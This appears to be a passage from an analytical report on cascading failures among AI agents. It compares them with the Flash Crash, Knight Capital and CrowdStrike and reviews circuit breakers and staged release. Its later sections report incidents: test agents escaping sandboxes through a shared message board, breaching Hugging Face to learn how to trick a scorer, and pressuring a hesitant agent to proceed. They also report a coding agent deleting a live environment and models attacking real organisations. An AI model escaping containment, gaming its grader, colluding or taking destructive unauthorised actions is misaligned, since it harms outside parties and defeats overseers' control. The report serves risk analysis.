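*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in groups of AI agents. In one, agents criticised each other's views until a minority that had been right abandoned its view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident probability because none of them checked what the earlier ones had found. These failures resemble herding and contagion on a small scale.

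*From Spark to Fire* (2026) also followed single errors through a group of agents. The researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many others adopted it after each message. When the agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. The paper's equations contain a threshold like the one in the contagion models, above which an error can spread rapidly, and an agent that receives the error from several neighbours is more likely to adopt it. Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment measures how errors spread but not how often they arise.

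When Hammond and colleagues had a model rewrite news articles repeatedly, each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of the remaining facts. A single rewrite would seem acceptable to most editors, but the losses built up because each version started from the previous one. An agent that checked the original article could have restored the missing facts. In a real chain of agents from several companies, the last agent may not have access to the original.

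#### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) more systematically compared ways of organising agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each the same tools and a similar computing budget. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The table shows the average results, with failure ratios calculated from the completion rates.

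| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Extra work from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Several agents working separately, with nobody comparing their answers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator checking the others' work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator, plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

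Kim and colleagues derive the figure of 17.2 from the agents' working records, as an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that failures increased seventeenfold. Agents working separately failed at only 1.18 times the rate of a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, such as their efficiency, this measure of error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance.

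The 17.2 figure isn't evidence of contagion either, because agents in that arrangement never communicate. A final step joins their answers, mistakes included. The comparison does support the use of checks. Groups that debated or had a coordinator made on average 23 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while groups whose agents worked separately made 5 per cent more.

When Kim and colleagues let agents that worked under a coordinator also message each other, the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent. The benefit of working in a group depended heavily on the task. Groups with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study different documents in parallel, but 50 per cent worse at planning, where each step depended on the one before.

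These groups contained at most nine agents, all working for the same user on one task. Kim and colleagues found that the number of exchanges grew faster than the number of agents, which makes it risky to extrapolate to thousands of agents. For some tasks they had only 20 examples for each combination, so individual comparisons on those tasks are imprecise, although the averages are more reliable.

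Records of failed tasks can't show how well agents correct each other, because they leave out the cases in which an agent caught a mistake and the task succeeded. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, which is a reasonable way to learn how communication breaks down. Researchers would have to count successful tasks too to estimate the chance that an error passes from one agent to the next, which is an input to the contagion models.

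### Agents that buy and sell

Agents that work for different owners are closer to the situation that matters for systemic risk. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mainly by researchers at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 agents act for customers and 300 for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish at a place with live music. It searches for restaurants, asks their agents questions, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the order meets every requirement, and benefits more if the price is low.

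When the search tool supplied the three most suitable businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results reduced the benefit to customers further. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

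All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never took the third, so a business gained a 10- to 30-fold advantage by replying first. In the companion test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers were identical too, taking the first one did the customer no harm. The habit would do harm only when a later offer was better, and it would then reward restaurants for fast replies instead of good food or low prices.

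The models differed much more in how easily businesses could deceive them. Some largely ignored false claims and other attempts at manipulation, while others sent every payment to the dishonest business. A customer can avoid that weakness by choosing a more resistant model, but switching would not have removed the preference for first offers, because models from every company in the test had it.

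Bad matches between customers and restaurants are harmful, but they don't cascade, since the restaurants stay open and one customer's poor choice does not cause another's. The result is more relevant to systemic risk as an example of a flaw that many firms could share without knowing it. A firm that tested its own agent on one offer at a time would miss the flaw, and a firm that compared its agent with its rivals' would find nothing unusual.

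Bansal and colleagues kept their market static, so neither the agents nor their owners learned from what happened. Real restaurants would soon discover that speed wins orders and invest in faster replies, which would make the bias more harmful. Customers unhappy with their meals might tell their agents to wait for three offers, which could remove most of the bias with little effort. The outcome would depend more on which side adapted first than on the size of the bias in the simulation.

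## Failures of earlier automated systems and the controls that followed

Conventional automated systems, which follow fixed rules, have already failed quickly and on a large scale. The closest precedents for a cascade among AI agents are the Flash Crash of 2010, the losses at the broker Knight Capital in 2012 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. These cases are well known because they were unusually bad, so they show how such failures unfold but not how often to expect them. Controls on trading and software releases have since had some real-world tests.

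### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares.

At 2.32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.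 Their trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

Traders who profit from price gaps between futures and shares bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms' systems then paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Each pause protected the firm, but together the pauses removed many buyers. Some sell orders could be matched only with placeholder bids, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a cent a share and others at $100,000.

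At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds. The futures stopped falling and began to recover. Many individual shares fell further before buyers returned, but by about 3 p.m. most were near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, disputed that its order had caused the crash, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. In 2015 American authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating E-Mini prices that day, a possible cause the official account had not mentioned. How much each possible cause contributed remains uncertain, but the crash is good evidence that trading programs can herd without any agreement between their owners. It did little lasting damage to the wider economy, so under the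 G20 guidance on systemic risk it was at most a near miss.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, which accounted for about ten per cent of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a technician had failed to update one of eight servers. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

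The servers ran a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The engineers activated the code by reusing a software flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not tested the function again.

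Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth, which still had the old code, activated Power Peg and kept sending orders because it did not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other stocks.

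Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails naming the disabled function before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They tried undoing the recent change, a standard remedy for bad software, but removing the new code from the seven working servers caused those to run Power Peg too. The errors lasted about 45 minutes, until Knight stopped sending the orders, and cost roughly $10 million a minute. Knight had no procedure for automatically halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

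In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. But Knight itself bore a very large loss and merged with a rival less than a year later. Liability would probably not have been enough to prevent the failure, because Knight already had a strong financial reason to avoid it, and a firm can respond to the cost of a risk only if it knows the risk exists.

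### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update sent on 19 July 2024 crashed machines at many customers at once.

The update contained data for recognising attacks, not new program code. In February CrowdStrike had introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied values for only 20. This did no harm at first because the earlier rules accepted any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read it. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a particular value in that field. When the software tried to read it, it went past the end of the list of 20 values in memory and crashed Windows.

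CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch because the tests also accepted anything in the last field, and because the program that validated new rules was written to expect all 21 values. Several earlier updates of the same type had worked without exposing the fault because none had used the faulty part. Several small errors had to coincide to cause the failure, much as in the accidents that Perrow described.

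The machines crashed because they shared a fault, not because the crashes passed from one to another. The damage spread when airlines, hospitals and other organisations lost the computers they needed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. Parametrix, a company that insures against outages, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so organisations with a mixture of systems kept some of them working.

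CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. But many that had already crashed could not start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers restored many within hours and that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a systemic failure in the broad sense, because services in unrelated industries stopped on the same day for the same reason.

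### Trading halts in the United States

The five-second pause during the Flash Crash is the simplest evidence that a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or slows activity at a set limit, can help. Futures and shares had been falling almost together, but CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, pointed out in testimony that futures stopped falling at the pause while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. The comparison is useful because both markets faced the same news, but other differences between them may have mattered too, and the exchange was defending its own product. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee agreed the pause had worked but said five seconds might be too short after major news.

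The SEC introduced trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010. In May 2012 it approved Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a moving price range, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. It also revised the market-wide halts. Falls of 7 and 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

The limits on individual shares faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy caused heavy selling at the opening. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade like a single share, fell steeply, and the limits set off 1,278 halts. Nearly half of the shares the funds held had not begun trading on the New York Stock Exchange because of other safeguards against extreme prices, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders therefore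 had trouble judging what the funds were worth. That difficulty cannot fully explain the funds' price swings, since a fund made up of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly.

Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) describes how exchanges worked to align their procedures after inconsistent responses had worsened a day of market disruption. CME Group (2010) had asked for uniform limits across markets straight after the Flash Crash. A halt on one market can remove information or buyers that a connected market needs, even when the halt works as intended.

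The market-wide halts were tested in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. FINRA (2022), the brokers' self-regulatory body, records that the first limit stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The exchanges and FINRA then studied the episode at the SEC's request. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and the SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022.

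The WFE, a trade body for stock exchanges, found that after the halts share prices steadied on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Investment Executive reported that the gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which made trading more expensive. Both studies come from organisations that run or represent exchanges. No one can know how those four days would have gone without the halts, and central banks were announcing emergency support in the same weeks.

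### China's halts and the magnet effect

China introduced its own market-wide halts at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended it for the day. Falls triggered both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January. On that second day trading ended at 9.58 a.m., according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). Since the market opened at 9.30 and the first halt took 15 minutes, investors had only about 13 minutes to trade.

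The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman said the halts had done more harm than good but were not the main reason for the slump. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* later found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

The probable reason is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early, while they still can, and so cause it. China's two limits made this worse because they were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, a further fall of that size would end trading for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do it at once. In the United States, the first two limits are six points apart, and reaching the second does not end the day's trading.

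*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that the effect does not depend on China's design. As prices approach a limit, the prospect of being unable to trade makes them more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's empirical analysis supports the model. But the WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the American halts in 2020, which would be surprising if they had been rushing to trade before a halt. The disagreement is hard to settle with only four American halts and two days of Chinese halts to study. In Chen and colleagues' model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, so they do not reject halts either.

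A halt seems most useful when prices have fallen because of an error or a temporary lack of buyers, as in the five-second pause of 2010. It gives people time to find the error or return to the market. If investors have a lasting reason to sell, a halt delays them and may make them rush to sell. An automatic limit responds the same way in both situations, which is an argument for short pauses and widely spaced limits.

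### Limits before a trade reaches the market

The SEC's market-access rule, which was meant to prevent losses like Knight's, was already mostly in force when they happened. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 and required brokers to comply with most of it from July 2011. It requires a broker's systems to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

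Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. It listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Most of the checks on erroneous orders came before the router, so the 212 orders passed them before the router multiplied them. The account that received the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not automatically stop orders. Staff had to watch a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits.

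Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that desk's system without checking whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3 per cent of what the later failure had already cost, so it probably added little to the incentive to be careful. The legal precedent may matter more. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the SEC applied the rule to how a broker installs code and responds to incidents, as well as to its trading limits.

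The Knight case shows that a legal requirement does not ensure a working control. Knight had no effective limit at the point where the orders left, so the case is not evidence against trading limits. A cap there would have stopped the losses early without anyone needing to understand Power Peg. The rule's effectiveness at other brokers is harder to judge, because a blocked order causes no loss and usually attracts no public attention.

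### Staged release of ordinary software

Before the outage, according to its preliminary review (CrowdStrike, 2024), CrowdStrike released its program code in stages, starting with its own machines, but not its attack-recognition data, which has to reach customers quickly to be useful. After the outage, it began sending new attack-recognition rules to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, with time to collect data at each step. It also gave customers more control over when and where to accept updates. Staged release would very probably have caught the fault of 19 July, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. CrowdStrike described the changes less than three weeks after the outage, too early to measure how well they worked.

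*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors software releases on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Engineers apply a change to test machines, then to a small "canary" group, then to lightly used regions and finally to busier ones. Gandalf collects crashes, failed requests and other signs of trouble from across Azure, and uses their timing and location to estimate which release, if any, caused them. If the harm seems serious enough, it stops the release.

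It is hard to tell which release caused a fault because Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and about 45 per cent of its clusters of machines received several in one day. When faults appeared on more than 200 clusters around the time of an operating system update, the cause was defective firmware. Most catastrophic problems appeared within an hour, which Gandalf's fast analysis covers, but one fault took more than 32 hours to emerge. A slower analysis uses 30 days of data to find such faults, though by then a release may already have reached every region.

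Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in releases to the machines that host customers' work. Its precision on these releases was 92.4 per cent, so about one in 13 of its alarms was false. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100 per cent, meaning that bad releases caused no high-impact incidents. Gandalf could have missed smaller faults without lowering that figure.

For the services that manage Azure, Gandalf's reported precision is 94.9 per cent and its reported recall is 99.8 per cent, with two false alarms and two missed problems in more than 1,200 regional releases. These figures are inconsistent under the usual definitions. If two false alarms were 5.1 per cent of all alarms, there were about 39 alarms, of which 37 were correct. With two problems missed, Gandalf would have caught 37 of 39, a recall of about 95 per cent. The 99.8 per cent looks more like the share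 of all releases in which it missed nothing. A recall of 95 per cent would still be a good result, but it would leave one bad release in 20 undetected.

Ten of the eleven researchers worked at Microsoft, and they had no comparable set of releases without Gandalf. Engineers or simpler monitors might have stopped some of the 155 failures that Gandalf caught, so the count does not measure how many outages it prevented. The 155 failures are still much stronger evidence than a single incident, and they show that gradual release with automatic monitoring can find many serious faults that testing has missed.

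Releasing in stages helps only if the early stages use the faulty part. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the orders that would activate it did not arrive until 1 August. By then the installation was supposedly complete, so the stages had tested almost nothing.

### What carries over to AI agents

Staged release should work well for a model update that makes agents crash or fail at most of their tasks. It should work less well when agents complete tasks incorrectly, because Gandalf relies on signals such as crashes and failed requests. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may produce no such signal. Agents' behaviour also varies with each customer's data and instructions, so a small test group is less likely to represent the rest.

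Li and colleagues note that a change to one service can leave that service working while breaking another that depends on it. Gandalf can detect this because Microsoft runs both services, an advantage that firms using agents usually don't have. If one company's new agent causes errors in another company's systems, both companies may lack the records needed to trace the errors to the agent.

Investigators of the Flash Crash had records that identified the roughly 250 firms that traded E-Minis during the crucial hour, and they published preliminary findings within twelve days (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). No comparable register of AI agents or their actions exists across the economy, so people responding to a cascade might not know whom to call or what to switch off.

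It is also harder to find a place to halt AI agents. An exchange can stop trading in a share because the trades pass through its own computers, though American share trading is split between several exchanges and coordinating them took years. Agents work across clouds, payment systems and company databases that no single operator controls, so circuit breakers for them would have to rely on model developers, cloud companies or the services that agents use. A pause may also do more damage, because investors can usually wait 15 minutes but a hospital whose scheduling agents stop halfway through a task may not be able to.

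The largest difference between automated trading and AI agents is how easily their actions can be reversed. Cancelling a trade only requires changing financial records, and exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of the Flash Crash, though Knight had to accept most of its losses. Nobody can recall a confidential file that an agent has sent to a stranger, so halting the agent after the first signs of trouble is too late.

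Limits applied before an agent acts are therefore the most promising of these controls for agents, because they work even if nobody notices the damage or understands its cause. A cap on the number or total value of an agent's payments is close to the limit that Knight lacked. Such a cap works against repeated actions, like the millions of trades that lost Knight $460 million. It could not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which did its damage with a single command, but requiring separate authorisation for that command could have.

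## Incident reports on AI agents, 2025 and 2026

The Flash Crash and the losses at Knight Capital are well documented because regulators could demand records from the firms involved. Most accounts of failures by AI agents come instead from the companies responsible, employees who speak anonymously to journalists, or users who post screenshots. Companies and their critics often agree on much of what happened but disagree on whether AI was to blame.

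### Amazon's cloud outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people because AWS never released its internal report, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains. Employees said the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The newspaper's story, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, adds that the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person.

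Amazon blames the outage on misconfigured access controls, not AI. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but does not explain how its engineers restored the service.

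In both accounts, the permissions were too broad, so the dispute is mostly about what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, though it is harder to know whether a person would have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require error rates for comparable changes made with and without the tools, and Amazon's public statement doesn't include any.

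The damage was small compared with that of a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* attributes that outage to an error in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, not to AI coding tools.

The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon first replied that the outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two replies may be compatible if the event affected only systems outside AWS, but outsiders cannot check this.

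### Amazon's shop outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026 Amazon's online store failed for nearly six hours, which Techzine attributes to an error in software code. Customers could not complete purchases or see prices and account information. The failure was one of four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal briefing for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

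Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to the company, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake had a wider effect than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Amazon also denies reports that it introduced new approval rules for AI-assisted changes.

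Amazon does not say which incident involved AI or how many orders were lost. It is therefore not established that AI contributed to the six-hour outage, and it would be a mistake to attribute all the orders lost that week to AI.

Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, because an engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. But the tool did not act alone, since the engineer carried out the advice. Having a person between the AI and the live system did not prevent the failure, presumably because the engineer had no quick way to tell that the wiki was out of date.

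Amazon's statement also covers outages over about a week, while the passage deleted from the briefing described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. AI could have played a part in one incident that week and in several others since the summer. The writer may have deleted the passage to hide an embarrassing finding or to remove a premature one.

Staff cuts are another possible cause. Amazon cut 16,000 office jobs in January, and engineers told the Financial Times that they had more urgent faults to deal with as a result. Amazon disputes this. If a company adopts AI tools and cuts staff in the same months, a rise in outages does not show which change was responsible.

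### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

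OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to know what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board and got onto the internet through it. They entered an application that another company's customer was running, and then Hugging Face's systems. There they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and acquired credentials for the company's messaging platform. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

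METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but they divided up the work, asked each other for help and shared what they discovered.

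*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

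The messages also affected what agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that it had no authority to attack Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI lists this readiness to adopt other agents' goals among four causes of the incident, alongside cheating, unauthorised communication and persistence with tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among those 198.

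Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Six days later, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity and staff began stopping the tests. The company had missed earlier chances to act. Agents had first left messages for each other on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. In early July, staff responding to a related security problem rebuilt the shared service, which erased the agents' message board, but the leaders of that response did not realise what the agents had been using the service for. The agents set up a new board the day the rebuild finished. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published in December, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock agents in after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as fast.

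There is little dispute about the main events. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions from its side, so the evidence for the intrusion does not come from OpenAI alone. The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they relied on about 1,300 records that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from a single week. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its planned remedies. On those questions, the public depends largely on OpenAI and the outside advisers it chose.

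### Other incidents during tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, a Romanian account of a Guardian story, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had carried out a hacking campaign against real people.

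One run in twelve is a high rate of unauthorised actions, but it does not measure how often customers' agents behave this way. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that all three organisations' incidents happened during security tests with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, rather than in ordinary commercial use. It also warns against treating the incidents as one problem, because different controls failed in each. Better isolation might have contained OpenAI's agents, for example, while Anthropic first needed to configure its tests correctly.

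All three disclosures came between 21 July and 4 August, but the failures were spread over months. Companies probably looked harder for such incidents, or felt more pressure to report them, once the intrusion at Hugging Face was public. The cluster of disclosures is therefore poor evidence that failures suddenly became more frequent.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory tries to find failures in ordinary use by collecting posts on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method and reports the first results. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI and contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model narrowed nearly 3.4 million posts to about 183,000, and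 a stronger one scored those from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had concealed something or acted against its user's intentions. Posts that scored 5 or more counted as cases, and 698 cases remained after the researchers merged reports of the same event.

The scoring agreed with human judgement about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other, though the researchers checked this on only 52 posts. Nearly three quarters of the cases scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, which can mean partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one case scored 8 and none scored 9.

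Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July 2026 and more than 1,600 in the year so far. The table's exact figures for June and July come from IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Period | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
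| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

Cases nearly doubled from June to July, as headlines reported, but June was a low starting point. If the year's total of 1,664 covers cases through the end of July, January to May averaged 240 cases a month. Assuming the method stayed the same, the July rate was no higher than the rate in February and March. July may still be the calendar month with the most cases, because the earlier peak was split between February and March.

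The count includes only failures that a user noticed, captured in a screenshot and posted on X, so it does not measure how often agents misbehave. Most of the users who post are software developers. If alarming news raised the share of noticed failures posted on X from one in fifty to one in twenty-five, the count would double without any change in the agents. The Hugging Face disclosures, also in July, may have had such an effect. The Observatory does not know how many agents were running, so more cases could also mean more use.

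Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in public attention. Between the first and last months of their study, cases rose 4.9 times, while all posts that appeared to describe such behaviour rose only 1.7 times. Increased discussion is therefore less likely to explain the whole rise in cases, though users may also have become better at documenting what they saw.

One coding agent deleted a live system holding two and a half years of students' work. Another, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive, including years of photos. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. They could not verify every report, but enough of the cases are plausible to show that agents sometimes evade restrictions outside laboratories too. However, the known incidents in which agents broke into other organisations came from tests.

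### Which failures become public

A company can usually keep a failure secret if it affects only its own systems. AWS did not publish its report on the Kiro outage, and OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face intrusion became public after Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion. Public records therefore probably overrepresent failures that spread from one organisation to another, and using them to estimate how often failures spread would give too high a figure.

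Secrecy can keep the public from seeing that a fault is common. If the same flaw wasted a few hours of work at each of two hundred firms, each firm might assume the mistake was its own and say nothing.

Press attention also distorts the databases. The OECD's incident monitor relies heavily on news stories. Its entry on the March outages, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), presents the disputed explanation as fact and lists AWS among the affected services, although Amazon denies that AWS was affected. Another entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), logs a news story about the Observatory's July figures as an incident, so a count of the monitor's entries would include a story about another count.

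The AI Incident Database, which collects submitted reports, added 109 records from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026) cautions in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all new records describe events from the three months in which they were added. The increase of about a third is in the number of records the editors added, which depends partly on how much others had written about AI failures.

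### Cascades on a small scale

The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest case of contagion among AI agents. Discoveries, a mistaken belief about the scorer and a willingness to attack outsiders all spread from agent to agent. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack. This figure excludes agents that never found the board, so it does not show how far a similar outbreak would spread elsewhere. It also cannot be used as the transmission probability in the contagion models, because the agents read a shared board instead of passing messages along separate connections.

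Contagion may not explain all of this activity. Most of it came from copies of one unusually persistent model, working on the same test with the same incentive to cheat, so some copies might have attacked outside systems even if they had read no messages. Investigators could estimate the board's effect by comparing its users with otherwise similar agents that never found it.

On 4 July the agents also used the shared internal service so heavily that it became unavailable, although none of them needed it to fail. The outage stayed within OpenAI's research systems and did not affect its customers.

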